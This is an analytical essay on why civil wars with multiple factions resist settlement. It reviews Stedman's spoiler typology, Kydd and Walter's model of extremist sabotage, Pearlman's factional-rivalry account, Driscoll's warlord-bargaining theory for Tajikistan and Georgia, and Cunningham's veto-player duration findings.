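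Stedman judges success by whether a spoiler ends up weaker or stronger relative to its opponents. By that measure the strategy worked, but it made UNTAC dependent on the SOC, whose police had intimidated and killed opposition members throughout the campaign. When the SOC's party lost to FUNCINPEC, it rejected the result, some of its officials declared a region independent, and it obtained more cabinet posts than its vote justified. In July 1997 the party's leader, Hun Sen, attacked FUNCINPEC and drove its leader into exile. Stedman classes the SOC as a greedy spoiler that UNTAC failed to manage. UNTAC's success against one faction therefore contributed to its failure with another, a problem that arises only when a custodian has several factions to manage.

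### RENAMO and inducement

The war in Mozambique had two sides, and the rebels, RENAMO, seemed as unlikely to make peace as the Khmer Rouge. South Africa had trained RENAMO, which killed civilians indiscriminately and forced children to fight. People called it the Khmer Rouge of Africa. It signed an agreement with the government in October 1992 and then boycotted its implementation for three months.

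The UN representative, Aldo Ajello, learned from the mediators that RENAMO's leader, Afonso Dhlakama, badly wanted recognition as a Mozambican nationalist who had fought for a just cause. Leaders of neighbouring countries overcame their distaste and met him as a legitimate national figure. Ajello also had $15 million from Italy to help RENAMO become a political party, which he could release as RENAMO complied.

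RENAMO kept asking for more, and Ajello sometimes gave it things that were not in the agreement. In October 1993 he used a visit by the Secretary-General to warn that the UN might leave, which brought new promises. The threat became less credible as the election approached, because the UN had spent 800 million dollars on the mission and was not going to leave before the vote. When RENAMO tried to boycott the election of October 1994 and reject the results, diplomats from Zimbabwe and South Africa warned Dhlakama that they would not accept it. He gave way, and RENAMO took its seats in parliament as the losing party.

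Stedman calls RENAMO a limited spoiler and credits inducement with most of the success. But the outcome also depended on the neighbours' threat and on both armies having demobilised to only several thousand soldiers each. Ogutcu Fu (2020) contrasts outside powers' broad support for Mozambique's agreement with Angola's much longer path to peace.

### Character or opportunity

Kelly Greenhill and Solomon Major (2006/07) challenged Stedman's emphasis on what spoilers want. In Pearlman's summary, they argue that spoilers emerge when shifts in the distribution of power give them a political opportunity, so capabilities matter more than motives. Stedman's own cases are a reasonable test of this, and Angola is the hardest of them for his view.

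Angola's government and UNITA both turned down power-sharing in 1991 because each expected to win the election. During the transition UNITA's army stayed disciplined, while the government's suffered from desertion and drunkenness. UNITA's generals told their leader, Jonas Savimbi, that a surprise attack could take the country. He then won 40 per cent of the presidential vote, against about 49.5 per cent for the incumbent, called the result fraudulent and went back to war. He kept fighting even after the United States urged the government to share power with him, and about 300,000 people died.

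| Faction | Stedman's type | Means of fighting on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khmer Rouge | Total | Gems and timber; little Chinese help after 1991; lost its former ally FUNCINPEC | Boycotted the election and declined |
| RENAMO | Limited | No valuable exports; South Africa wanted a settlement | Accepted defeat at the polls |
| UNITA | Greedy | Diamonds; arms through some neighbours; the stronger army in 1992 | Returned to war |

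Money and the balance of power among the factions could explain most of the results without Stedman's types. UNITA had money and a military advantage and chose war, while RENAMO had neither and settled. The Khmer Rouge had money, but the other factions had united against it. Stedman concedes part of this, writing that inducement might have worked on Savimbi if UNITA had been militarily weak and the outside powers had controlled all the rewards.

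Stedman replies that opportunity does not fully explain what leaders do with it. Savimbi, unlike Dhlakama, defined the war in all-or-nothing terms, and American officials in Luanda who had watched him closely thought from the start that concessions would fail. Stedman grants that his emphasis on personality raises questions about how much the situation matters, but he wanted to correct a tendency to explain every leader's behaviour by circumstances. His best evidence probably comes from cases like Zimbabwe, where the same side behaved differently after changing its leader. Even there, a side under heavy pressure may replace its leader because it has already decided to settle.

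Angola's next stage fits both theories. In November 1993 Savimbi returned to negotiations after the government had rearmed and recovered territory, the UN had imposed sanctions and Washington had recognised the government. Stedman can argue that a greedy spoiler reduced its aims when holding out became harder, while Greenhill and Major can argue that the opportunity had passed. Separating the two explanations would require comparing leaders who had similar armies and incomes but chose differently, and Stedman's five cases do not include a good pair.

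### How a small attack can end a peace

The factions discussed so far could all keep an army in the field. Extremists with a few dozen members cannot reopen a war by themselves, but they may be able to persuade others to do it. *Sabotaging the Peace* (Kydd and Walter 2002) presents a game-theoretic model of how this happens. In the model, moderates on two sides are trying to make peace, but neither side is sure it can trust the other's moderates. Extremists exploit that doubt by attacking, which forces the targeted side to decide whether the opposing moderates could not stop the attack or did not want to.

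The answer depends on how strong the moderates appear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government is making peace with rebel moderates. Compared with returning to war, continuing the peace would leave the government 10 units better off if the moderates are honest and 10 units worse off if they are dishonest. It will therefore continue only if it thinks they are more than 50 per cent likely to be honest. It begins 70 per cent confident that they are.

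Suppose the moderates are strong. Honest moderates suppress their extremists, so only one attempted attack in five gets through, while dishonest ones look away and four in five get through. Of 100 attempted attacks, 70 occur under honest moderates, and 14 of these get through. The other 30 occur under dishonest moderates, and 24 get through. After an attack, the government therefore puts the chance that the moderates are honest at 14 in 38, or 37 per cent, and abandons the process.

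If the moderates are weak, and even honest ones let seven attempts in ten through, the 70 honest cases produce 49 attacks and the 30 dishonest ones still produce 24. After an attack, the government's confidence that the moderates are honest falls only from 70 per cent to 67 per cent (49 out of 73), because it expected even honest moderates to fail most of the time. It therefore continues, and it would take seven successful attempts in a row to bring its confidence below half.

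This matches Kydd and Walter's main finding, that extremists are most likely to derail a peace when the targeted side thinks the opposing moderates are strong. It also means strong moderates have more to gain from preventing attacks. In the example, a failed attack raises the government's confidence in strong moderates from 70 to 90 per cent.

Moderates could protect the peace by convincing the other side that they were too weak to stop an attack, but dishonest moderates who had let it through would say the same thing. Kydd and Walter's later article, *The Strategies of Terrorism*, discusses why words rarely settle such questions. Earlier Soviet leaders had also professed good intentions, so Western opinion of the Soviet Union changed only after Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to real arms reductions. By the same reasoning, a moderate leader proves more by arresting popular militants, at some risk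 to his own position, than by condemning a bombing.

The model implies that fragmentation may make attacks more frequent but each one less damaging. Each new armed splinter group is another possible attacker, but its existence also makes clearer that the moderates do not control everyone. An attack by one of five independent groups is therefore weaker evidence of the moderates' bad faith than an attack by the only armed group.

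Kydd and Walter relate their finding to the Israeli–Palestinian peace process. The case fits their model in one respect, since smaller Palestinian factions attacked Israel while the official leadership negotiated. But it is hard to show from a single process that trust was the mechanism. Israelis might turn against talks after a bombing because they were angry, or because they blamed their own government for failing to protect them. Extremists might also attack to provoke harsh reprisals that would radicalise their own moderates, as Rui de Figueiredo and Barry Weingast argue. The strongest evidence for the trust explanation would be similar attacks that had different effects depending on how strong the moderates seemed at the time.

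Comparing treaties negotiated amid violence with treaties negotiated in quiet would not show whether violence makes them fail either, because the hardest negotiations may attract the most violence and would often fail without it. If extremists are as calculating as the model assumes, they also attack mainly when they expect to succeed, so the recorded attacks would make violence look more effective than it would be at a typical time.

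### Spoiling to lead one's own side

Pearlman argues that spoilers often target rivals on their own side, whereas Stedman, Kydd and Walter take the target to be the peace or the enemy. A peace process determines who speaks for a movement as well as what the enemy will concede. The faction invited to negotiate gains recognition, money and control of institutions, and its rivals lose by comparison. Where a movement has no accepted way of choosing its representatives, factions compete to represent it through both negotiation and violence. Pearlman expects the dominant faction to favour talks and weaker factions to be the most likely spoilers.

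Pearlman's evidence comes from the Palestine Liberation Organisation (PLO), an umbrella body led by Yasir Arafat's movement Fatah. The other member factions kept their own strategies and structures. After the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, the United States and the Soviet Union were willing to consider including the PLO in later rounds of a peace conference in Geneva. In June 1974 the Fatah leadership persuaded the PLO's parliament-in-exile to approve a programme that moved towards a two-state solution. Some observers attributed the shift to the military stalemate. Pearlman says the leaders were largely competing with Jordan to represent the Palestinians, while smaller factions that opposed the talks attacked Israel.

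The Democratic Front for the Liberation of Palestine, a small Marxist faction, endorsed an interim settlement before Fatah or any other Palestinian group did, which complicates Pearlman's prediction about weaker factions. In addition to a faction's rank, she considers its policy preferences, the resources it needs and how peace or violence would affect its access to them. These factors make the theory more realistic but harder to refute, because an analyst who knows what a faction did can usually find a resource it was seeking.

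She criticizes Stedman for asking how much spoilers want while neglecting what they want. Better terms should make a faction less hostile if it objects to the terms, but they may make it more hostile if it objects to a rival getting the credit, because they raise the rival's standing. Two factions can share land or ministries, but they can't both be the sole representative of the same people. For a faction concerned with its standing, a place in the delegation might help more than a larger share of land or ministries.

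Stedman allows for leaders who fear their followers, and his account of RENAMO centers on Dhlakama's wish for recognition. But in his scheme, a faction's internal troubles mostly explain why its leader hesitates, and would seldom be why it spoils the peace. Pearlman makes a similar criticism of Greenhill and Major. She argues that the balance of power gives a faction not only the chance to attack but also a motive, since a faction that ranks third in its movement has less to lose from a failed peace than the one that ranks first.

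Other work supports her general claim. In a later book on a hundred years of the Palestinian movement, Pearlman found that competition between factions creates new incentives for violence and that weak authority fails to restrain it. Political Violence at a Glance's *Power, Violence, and the Outcomes of National and Insurgent Movements* reports a similar argument, that groups care more about their own position within a movement than about its collective success. If so, the number of factions within each movement matters as well as the total. Five factions in five separate movements would have less of this rivalry than five factions competing to lead one.

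### Who decides which faction is the spoiler

Stedman holds that a public pact between just two of the warring parties is enough to create a peace process that others can spoil. Any two factions can therefore turn a third into a potential spoiler by making a deal without it, as Kabila and Bemba might have done to RCD-Goma. If the excluded faction keeps fighting as before, it is now called a spoiler, which suggests that it is the one preventing peace. Some critics therefore think the word serves those who drafted the agreement.

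In his notes, Stedman himself has trouble applying the term. He calls the Bosnian Serbs of 1995 a tough call and is unsure about the Somali warlord Mohammed Farah Aideed, because it isn't clear that either faced a real peace process. According to E-IR's *Reconciling Actor-Based and Context-Based Theories*, scholars are divided between narrow and broad definitions. Pearlman includes people who use means other than violence. Mitvim's *Spoilers of Peace and the Dilemmas of Conflict Resolution* (2012) applies the word to large parts of the Israeli and Palestinian mainstream who had lost hope in peace, a use so broad that it covers almost anyone who disagrees with a negotiator.

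Stedman accepts that calling a party a "spoiler" involves a judgement and thinks outsiders should make it openly. Some demands deserve refusal, and the Khmer Rouge's wish to expel ethnic Vietnamese civilians is a clear example. He argues that a custodian that claims neutrality while one side kills people has also taken a position, because its inaction signals to the killers that their conduct is acceptable.

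That is a good defence of judging demands on their merits, but it gives less reason to trust those judging them. Ogutcu Fu points out that states that intervene in civil wars often pursue their own interests. In Stedman's cases, such interests mostly protected factions from being called spoilers. Officials in Washington had long supported Savimbi and were slow to see what he was doing. In Cambodia, UNTAC watched the Khmer Rouge closely and overlooked the SOC, although Stedman says the Khmer Rouge's complaint about the SOC had some merit. A custodian will find it easier to condemn a faction whose cooperation it does not need.

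### What the typology can predict

Another objection is that the types are just labels for the outcome. An analyst can call a faction limited if it accepts concessions and keeps the peace, and greedy or total if it accepts them and fights anyway. The greedy type is the most problematic because its aims can grow or shrink, so almost any behaviour fits it. Stedman lists Savimbi as greedy, yet Savimbi had the all-or-nothing outlook that Stedman ascribes to total spoilers.

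Stedman says he assigned the spoiler types from evidence of intentions at the time. Akashi's letter supports him, since it described the Khmer Rouge's aims ten months before the election and the strategy based on it held up. Observers judged intentions less accurately in Mozambique and Angola. RENAMO's brutality led many experienced observers to expect it to act like the Khmer Rouge, and until late summer 1992 American and UN officials worried more about Angola's government than about UNITA.

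Some of Stedman's claims can be tested without knowing a faction's type. Anyone can see whether a faction has signed, and he predicts that signatories will cheat quietly while excluded groups attack openly. Monitors should therefore look for hidden battalions and restricted inspections among the signatories, and protect moderate politicians from the excluded groups. He also predicts that threatening to withdraw peacekeepers will work only on a faction that wants them there, which its earlier demands may reveal. UNITA is an awkward case for this prediction because it had asked for a larger UN force than the government wanted.

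One way to test Stedman's types is to meet a faction's stated demand and see whether it stops obstructing, as a limited spoiler should, or asks for more, as a greedy one should. But RENAMO, which Stedman classed as a limited spoiler, asked for more, and he acknowledges that inducement can have this effect even on a limited spoiler. The test would be more informative if the custodian had announced a final offer and shown that it would enforce it, as Zimbabwe and South Africa eventually did. The test is also dangerous, since a total spoiler can use the concession to prepare for war.

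*Fighting over peace* (2016) treats violence after peace agreements as predictable and manageable, and separates attacks meant to end an agreement from attacks meant to change its terms. Classifying an attack this way is a narrower judgement than assessing a leader's character, and a custodian could revise it as demands change. E-IR argues that responses based on the actor and on the context can work together, which seems right for a custodian who must act before motives are clear. An intact army, an independent income and a good chance of winning are easier to observe than a leader's ultimate aims. All three were present in Angola before the vote, and in August 1992 Savimbi told officials in Washington that a surprise attack could take the country.

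## The case that divided rebels can be easier to settle with

A government that faces several rebel groups may be able to make peace with smaller concessions than one that faces a single movement. In the earlier example of three claimants to a prize of 100, a united rebel side would want at least 45. A government facing two separate groups could settle with the larger for a little over 25 and move its troops against the smaller, which would then accept a little over 5. The government would concede about 30 in total, a third less than it would to a united movement.

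The political scientist Jesse Driscoll turned this intuition into a theory. *Commitment Problems or Bidding Wars?* (Driscoll 2012) argues that after highly fragmented wars, rulers often secure order by luring rebel commanders into the state with promises of future wealth, then playing them against one another. His main evidence comes from Tajikistan, where civil war broke out in 1992, less than a year after the country left the Soviet Union. *Warlord Politics After the Post-Soviet Wars* (Driscoll 2014), a manuscript published as a book in 2015, sets out the full model and adds Georgia as a second case.

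### How commanders install a president

The players in Driscoll's model are warlords, meaning commanders with private armies, in a state whose institutions have collapsed. They choose simultaneously whether to fight for the capital or join others in installing a civilian president. If enough of them join to hold the capital, a number Driscoll calls the stability threshold, foreign governments recognise the new regime, and aid, loans and investment follow. Otherwise the war goes on. The president controls the new money and decides which of the warlords who installed him will share it. Those he picks can accept their share or attempt a coup, and those he leaves out get nothing.

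Suppose, with invented numbers, that six equally strong commanders are fighting over a state worth 60 and that fighting costs each of them 4. Each can expect to gain 6 from fighting (a sixth of 60, minus 4). Recognition would raise the state's value to 150, three commanders are enough to hold the capital, and a coup succeeds one time in ten. A commander in the inner circle can therefore expect to gain 11 from a coup (a tenth of 150, minus 4). The president offers three commanders 11 each, which leaves them no reason to overthrow him, and keeps the other 117.

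The commanders can work this out before they install him. If five of them join, each has a three-in-five chance of receiving 11, which is worth 6.6 and beats the 6 he expects from war. If the sixth also joined, everyone's odds would fall to three in six, worth 5.5, so he does better outside. Driscoll calls this outcome partial incorporation, in which one coalition runs the capital while other commanders go on fighting or smuggling at the edges of the country. If the sixth commander then loses a foreign sanctuary and his prospects outside fall from 6 to 5, he joins too, which produces full incorporation.

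The six commanders in this example are identical, yet one of them ends up a rebel. Driscoll infers that a commander's refusal to join the state need not reflect his religion, region or grievances, even if he later explains it that way. The model also has an outcome in which everybody fights, because a commander who expects all the others to fight for the capital does best to fight for it too, however much money foreign donors have promised. Aid offered at the last minute may only make the capital more valuable to whoever wins it.

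### Why nobody disarms

Driscoll's commanders avoid the dangerous transition that Walter described, because they never disarm. They may become ministers or police chiefs, but they keep their men and guns, and the president pays them because they could remove him. No outside power has to guarantee the arrangement. The payments are mostly corrupt and include jobs in the security ministries, smuggling monopolies and rigged sales of state property.

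This solves the commitment problem only for the commanders in the inner circle. The president cannot credibly promise to pay all five commanders who installed him, because they know he needs only three. The two he drops keep their guns at first but lose their armies, because fighters leave a commander who can't pay them. Driscoll describes joining the state as a "liquidation lottery", in which commanders knowingly accept a risk of ruin for a chance of wealth.

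In this model, adding commanders can make settlement easier. With ten commanders instead of six, a war over 60 is worth only 2 to each of them. If all ten join, each has a 30% chance of receiving 11, worth 3.3 on average, so nobody stays out. The president still pays 33 in total. A commander gains nothing by holding out, because the president can turn to somebody else.

The result depends heavily on the threshold. If the threshold rose with the number of commanders, the president's total payments would rise too, and if foreign governments demanded that all ten commanders take part, the president could not replace any of them. Even then, Driscoll's president pays each commander only the value of a coup, because the president alone makes offers and makes them once. A commander who could make a counteroffer would have the same reason to sign last as a veto player in Cunningham's theory. The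 model describes a setting in which most factions are dispensable, so it does little to refute the argument about holding out.

### Tajikistan, 1992–2006

The Tajik factions formed largely along regional lines that Soviet rule had hardened. Heathershaw and Mullojonov (2018) estimate, in a case study for the British government's *Elite Bargains and Political Deals Project*, that the war killed more than 50,000 people. In November 1992 the parliament met on a collective farm in the north, with 24 field commanders attending, and chose Emomali Rahmon, a little-known former farm director, as leader. His sponsor was Sangak Safarov, who had spent 23 years in prison and now led the Popular Front, a coalition of militias that captured the capital, Dushanbe, the next month. Driscoll lists 11 men in Rahmon's first cabinet, including two unofficial members. Five of the 11, including the interior minister,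 had commanded at least 30 armed men.

Installing a president made Dushanbe more dangerous for a time. New militias formed because the prospect of foreign money made a place in the state worth fighting for, and they fought one another over checkpoints and bazaars. Duursma and Fliervoet (2020) argue more generally in *Fueling Factionalism?* that negotiations aggravate existing divisions inside rebel groups and make those groups more likely to split. Some wars may therefore have many factions because a settlement is in prospect, which complicates any claim that the factions delay the settlement.

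Driscoll thinks this violence also informed the commanders. Those who could not keep their men under attack dropped out, and the rest learned how strong their rivals were. About a third of the Tajik fighters he interviewed said they had left militia life because they feared for their lives. Cunningham expects fighting among many sides to leave everyone unsure who is winning, but in Dushanbe it seems to have separated the strong commanders from the weak within about two years, though civilians were harmed in the process.

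Rahmon gained his independence partly by luck. In March 1993 Safarov and another leading commander, Faizali Saidov, died in a shootout with each other. In November 1994 Rahmon won a fraudulent election against his former prime minister, Abdumalik Abdullojonov, and gave more of the best posts to supporters from his home region. Moscow accepted the result and sent 15 billion roubles, which paid government salaries for the first time since Tajikistan became independent. Once everyone could see which commanders had lost their protection, those commanders' fighters left the streets within days.

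The opposition militias, which had retreated to Afghanistan and the mountains, made peace in 1997 as the United Tajik Opposition (UTO). The agreement promised them 30 per cent of government posts, a quota Rahmon never fully met. It also required them to disarm, but by the end of 1998 the authorities had registered 6,238 opposition fighters and collected only 2,119 weapons. By March 2000 the army had absorbed nearly 4,500 of these fighters, mostly in units of their own. This matches the model, in which armed men join the state and keep their weapons.

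In November 1998 Mahmud Khudoiberdiev, who commanded a faction that the talks had excluded, attacked Khujand, the country's second city, and more than 1,000 troops briefly held the centre. The forces that drove them out included those of Suhrob Kosimov, who had fought for the government, and Mirzo Ziyoev, the UTO's former military commander, who was now a minister. The two former enemies fought on the same side because both now had something to lose if the peace collapsed.

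Driscoll (2016) released his data on the regime's purges of field commanders from 1992 to 2006, and an appendix to his book describes 97 warlords without naming them. According to Heathershaw and Mullojonov, Driscoll found that militias from the government side were no more likely to survive the consolidation than those from the opposition. This fits a model in which the president regards commanders as interchangeable and does not reward past loyalty. The government jailed Ghaffor Mirzoev, the head of the presidential guard, in 2004, and the former opposition commander Mahmadruzi Iskandarov in 2005. Ziyoev lost his ministry in 2006 and died violently in 2009.

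These later purges fit the model less well than they seem to. In the model, a commander in the inner circle is safe because he could still launch a coup, yet Mirzoev fell about 12 years after he began attending cabinet meetings. *Coup-Proofing* (2015), a chapter of Driscoll's published book, traces how the presidents of Tajikistan and Georgia began as puppets and became so entrenched that hardly anyone could imagine the state without them. As a president becomes harder to remove, his commanders' threat of a coup weakens, and his promises to them become less credible. The commitment problem may have emerged only after a decade, when the commanders were too weak to restart the war.

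### Other reasons the Tajik war ended

Heathershaw and Mullojonov regard Driscoll's theory as the best academic explanation of the settlement, but they give outside pressure a larger role in the 1997 agreement. The UTO depended on allies in Afghanistan who were losing ground to the Taliban. From 1995 these allies cut its supplies, and later told it to move all its units into Tajikistan by the end of 1996. Russia and Iran pushed the two sides towards a deal. Driscoll's model can account for this, because losing a sanctuary lowers a commander's reservation value, but it means that much of the peace came from outsiders closing off the option of continued war.

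Driscoll answers that Russia committed itself to Rahmon only after local commanders had formed a coalition and Rahmon had shown he could manage an election. The timing of the money supports him, but the timing of Uzbekistan's help does not, because its aircraft and ground troops had already helped capture Dushanbe in 1992.

In a review that shares the published book's title, *Warlords and Coalition Politics in Post-Soviet States*, Shesterinina (2018) admires Driscoll's fieldwork, which included 173 interviews with former combatants, but asks whether warlords really foresaw the foreign money or whether the men he interviewed were repeating a story that took shape afterwards. For example, Driscoll recounts a Georgian militia leader's warning in 1992 that the president he was about to install would have them all on a leash or in jail within five years, but thinks the quotation is almost certainly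 apocryphal. If the commanders did not foresee what was coming, the state may still have absorbed them one at a time, but they were not knowingly entering a lottery.

### A simulated war

One country cannot show what fragmentation does in general. Findley and Rudloff (2012), in *Combatant Fragmentation and the Dynamics of Civil Wars*, built a computer model in which they could vary it. The agents are simple programmed combatants, not AI systems, and they belong to two opposing coalitions. Each starts with a random strength and an imperfect belief about the others' strength. The combatants negotiate and fight, revising their beliefs after each round, until they settle or one side wins. With fragmentation switched on, a combatant may split at random and produce a new one that fights and bargains for itself, up to a limit of ten.

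Findley and Rudloff found that fragmentation did not always lengthen the war and that wars with fragmenting combatants often ended in negotiated agreements. They present this as contrary to what the literature on spoilers and extremists would suggest. They ran 1,134 experiments, varying factors such as the probability of a split and how quickly combatants learned, and ran each setting 1,000 times in the main experiments on fragmentation. Raising the limit on combatants to 15 or 21 gave similar results.

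The simulation shows that longer wars do not follow from splits alone when combatants learn about each other by fighting. Anyone who claims that splits must prolong such a war has to say what further condition makes them do so. Findley and Rudloff claim no more than that, and they warn that their word "experiment" does not mean an empirical test. The simulation does not show how often real wars resemble the settings that produced quick settlements. Its combatants also revise their beliefs by simple rules, which seem to leave little room for a leader who foresees that the last to sign will get the most. If holding out is the main way that extra factions delay peace, a model whose combatants have little foresight will understate the delay.

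Combatants reached agreement relatively quickly under settlement rules that did not require everyone's consent, because fewer of them had to agree. Findley and Rudloff doubted that real wars end so easily and pointed to Darfur, where fighting continued after the Sudanese government and one faction of the main rebel movement signed an agreement in May 2006. This is close to Cunningham's own position, since splits do little harm if the new factions' consent is unnecessary and more harm if it is required.

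### Money, office and causes

Driscoll's argument requires a state with enough wealth to share. If recognition raised the value of the invented state from 60 to only 80, a place in the inner circle would be worth 4, less than the 6 a commander expects from war, so nobody would install a president. In the post-Soviet wars, the extra wealth came from abroad. In *Revisionist History*, the opening chapter of his book, Driscoll (2015) says that commanders understood how much foreign powers would pay for local order, because order gives investors markets and foreign armies intelligence. A poor country that no outside power cares about may have just as many commanders willing to settle for money, but no one to pay them.

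The commanders also have to want what the state can give. Eurasianet, a regional news site, reported Driscoll's remark that by the end many fighters in Tbilisi and Dushanbe were fighting over who would get the best flats and the interior ministry jobs. Flats and jobs can be divided, unlike the policies in Gallop's model. Heathershaw and Mullojonov take a similar view of the Tajik talks of 1996–7, which dealt mainly with positions for the elite. Even most of the so-called Islamists accepted a secular state. Heathershaw and Mullojonov doubt that the settlement could work where grievances and ethnic divisions run deeper and outside powers disagree.

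In Georgia's separatist regions, by contrast, Abkhaz and South Ossetian commanders stayed out of the Georgian state. Driscoll attributes this to Russian protection, which gave them more than any Georgian president could offer. That may be a sufficient explanation, but a commander who wants his own state would refuse a ministry even without a foreign protector. Driscoll's model does not include such a preference, and he acknowledges that it cannot explain why some separatists succeeded and others failed. A movement that Stedman would call a total spoiler might accept the ministry and use it to prepare for the next war.

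Where the bargain works, the order it produces can be ugly. In Georgia, an associate of President Eduard Shevardnadze quoted in *Coup-Proofing* said that a militia leader or his lieutenants came in every day with property deeds and arrest warrants for the president to sign. In Tajikistan, Rahmon's family came to dominate the state, and Heathershaw and Mullojonov call the result an illiberal peace. Heathershaw's *What does the Hoji Halim rebellion tell us about conflict management* lists several rebellions by commanders inside state structures between 2008 and 2012. None of them brought back the civil war. For someone living in Dushanbe in 1993, a corrupt peace was probably a great improvement, though it left the prewar regional inequalities largely in place, with a different region on top.

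### Concessions to a divided movement

A government can make concessions to a divided movement by buying off commanders one at a time, and this can serve its interests without ending the dispute. A concession to one of two rebel groups halves the number of groups the government faces, but the other may fight on. The payment may also encourage imitators, as it did in Dushanbe, where young men formed militias hoping the state would buy them out too.

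In *Actor Fragmentation and Civil War Bargaining*, Kathleen Gallagher Cunningham argues that divisions inside an opposition movement generate civil conflict because they worsen the commitment and information problems. A state has more trouble knowing what would satisfy a divided movement and whether those who accept a deal can make the others keep to it. Driscoll's commanders are easier to deal with on both counts, because they want money and office and each has to guarantee only his own men's compliance. A separatist movement whose factions disagree over how much autonomy to accept is harder to settle with, since paying one faction's leader may only drive his followers to a rival.

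### What a defender of the veto-player theory can answer

A defender of David Cunningham's theory can reply that most of Driscoll's commanders were never veto players, because they could not have continued the war alone. The armies in Dushanbe dispersed as soon as their captains lost their patrons. On this view, Tajikistan had dozens of armed groups but few veto players, and the theory never predicted that the other groups would prolong the war. The separatists in Georgia, who could fight on, did block a settlement.

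The defender can also point out that the 1997 agreement had two sides. The opposition had organised itself into the United Tajik Opposition (UTO) to negotiate, and Heathershaw and Mullojonov note that unofficial talks in Moscow are widely credited with giving it some coherence. The agreement was signed after many factions had combined into two delegations, which is roughly the approach Cunningham's theory supports. Driscoll would say that this unity was superficial. He quotes a former UN official who thought the main misunderstanding about the UTO was the belief that it was united.

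The two theories also define peace differently. In a partial incorporation, the capital is calm and foreign embassies are open, while a few commanders fight on in the mountains. Driscoll treats this as an order that can last and may later absorb the holdouts. Under the Uppsala threshold, the same civil war may still be going on. Part of the disagreement about whether fragmentation helps or hurts is therefore about whether a state has to settle with everyone before the war counts as over.

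The defence makes the theory impossible to disprove if researchers count any faction the government bought off as having lacked a veto. To test the theory fairly, they have to judge each faction's aims, cohesion and strength before knowing how the war ended. That would have been hard in Tajikistan in 1992, when militias were changing sides and commanders.

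## Do wars with more factions last longer?

If each extra veto player makes a settlement harder to reach, wars with more of them should last longer. Cunningham tested this in 2006 with a new dataset that records, month by month, all the parties to every civil war that began after the Second World War. He counted only the parties that met his three criteria for a veto player, and found a strong correlation between their number and the length of the war.

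The monthly record matters because factions come and go. A single count of factions for the whole Second Congo War would include the RCD's fragments from the first weeks, though the movement split a year later. With monthly data, a researcher can see how many veto players there were in each month and whether the war ended then.

Cunningham went further in his 2011 book. *Testing the effect of veto players on duration* reports that wars with more veto players lasted substantially longer, and that individual veto players also seemed to fight longer when there were others in the same war. The second result is more useful for judging his theory.

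### How much longer

In his book, Cunningham estimates that a war with four veto players is almost four times as likely to last at least thirteen years as a war with two. The government normally counts as a veto player, so the comparison is typically between a war with three rebel groups and a war with one.

Cunningham also writes on the Oxford University Politics Blog that one more veto player can cut the chance that an ongoing war ends in a given period, such as the coming month, by two-thirds. This is a hazard ratio of one third. A hazard ratio is the risk of an event when some factor is present divided by the risk when it is absent, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

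To see how the two figures relate, suppose a war with two veto players has a 1 per cent chance of ending in any month, and each additional veto player cuts that chance by two-thirds.

| Veto players | Chance of ending each month | Still going after 2 years | After 13 years | After 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 79% | 21% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.33% | 92% | 59% | 37% |
| 4 | 0.11% | 97% | 84% | 72% |

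After thirteen years, 84 per cent of the wars with four veto players are still going, compared with 21 per cent of those with two. The first share is four times the second, so Cunningham's two figures are consistent with each other. But the ratio would be only 1.2 after two years and nearly 15 after 25, so "four times" means little unless the thirteen-year period is also given.

It also doesn't mean that the war lasts four times as long, since the average length in the example triples with each added veto player, from about 8 years to 25 and then 75. The last number is an extrapolation, because a dataset that starts in 1945 couldn't have shown an average of 75 years when Cunningham was writing. He writes that an additional veto player *can* reduce the chance of an ending by two-thirds, and the effect of a fourth or fifth may well be smaller.

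### The last group to stop

Some of this pattern would appear even if extra factions had no effect on bargaining, because a war ends only when the last group stops fighting. Suppose a government fights three rebel groups, each of which has a 1 per cent chance of stopping in any month, and none of which affects the others. After thirteen years, each group has a 21 per cent chance of still fighting, but the chance that at least one of them is still fighting is 50 per cent. The war is therefore more than twice as likely to last thirteen years as a war against only one of these groups.

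Monthly data can exaggerate how much additional factions prolong a war. If a researcher lowers the count whenever a group leaves, a war with three rebel groups will rarely end while the count is three, because several groups rarely stop fighting in the same month. The count will usually fall to two and then one before the war ends. This makes peace look less likely in months with many groups.

Researchers can avoid this by measuring how long each group fights, which is why Cunningham's finding about individual veto players is useful. In their 2009 study of government–rebel dyads, Cunningham and colleagues also recorded when each rebel group entered and left its war. They covered 404 dyads in 273 conflicts and treated renewed fighting as part of the same conflict unless at least two calendar years had passed without fighting. About three quarters of the conflicts had only one dyad, but Chad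 had 13.

They used a Cox model, a statistical method that compares dyads that end at a given age with those of the same age that continue. It doesn't require the researcher to assume how the risk of ending changes as a war gets older. They were mainly interested in rebel strength, so they included the number of groups only as a yes-or-no control for whether another dyad was active in the same conflict. They also controlled for national income, population, democracy, ethnic diversity, and whether the conflict was ethnic, was a coup attempt or took place in a colony.

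A government and a rebel group were about 32 per cent less likely to stop fighting at any given time when another such pair was active, with a margin of error from about 12 to 47 per cent. A second version of the model, with a simpler measure of rebel strength, estimated 33 per cent. The effect was about as large as that of rebels holding territory, which lowered the chance of an ending by about 30 per cent.

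This supports Cunningham's claim, though the effect is only half the size of his estimate of two-thirds. One likely reason is that the yes-or-no measure includes groups too weak or divided to be veto players. Another is that the dyadic design leaves out the delay caused by waiting for the last group to stop.

The same study looked at how dyads ended, leaving out coups and colonial wars. Of 288 endings, 24 per cent were formal agreements, 22 per cent were government victories and 16 per cent were rebel victories. In the remaining 39 per cent, the fighting mostly petered out. With another dyad active, the odds of an agreement were nearly 40 per cent lower, but so were the odds that the fighting would peter out, and the odds of a government victory were 43 per cent lower. Only rebel victory became slightly more likely. This is not the pattern we would expect if extra factions prolonged wars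 by making bargaining harder, which should mainly reduce the number of agreements.

Each of these four estimates is too imprecise to mean much alone. Together, they raise the possibility that governments facing several groups have trouble winning wars as well as settling them. An army that must guard two fronts cannot concentrate on either, which would lengthen a war even if nobody held out for a better deal.

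### Interveners and divided movements

Cunningham found in 2010 that foreign states prolong wars mainly when they have an agenda of their own, which tests a different part of the theory. Allies that only want their side to win also bring troops and weapons, so extra firepower alone would not explain the difference, but a new set of demands might.

The result does not quite isolate the effect of those demands, because a state with its own agenda can also wait more easily than the local combatants can. Such states may also choose which wars they enter. A government too weak to keep foreign armies out may be too weak to end its war, whatever those armies want.

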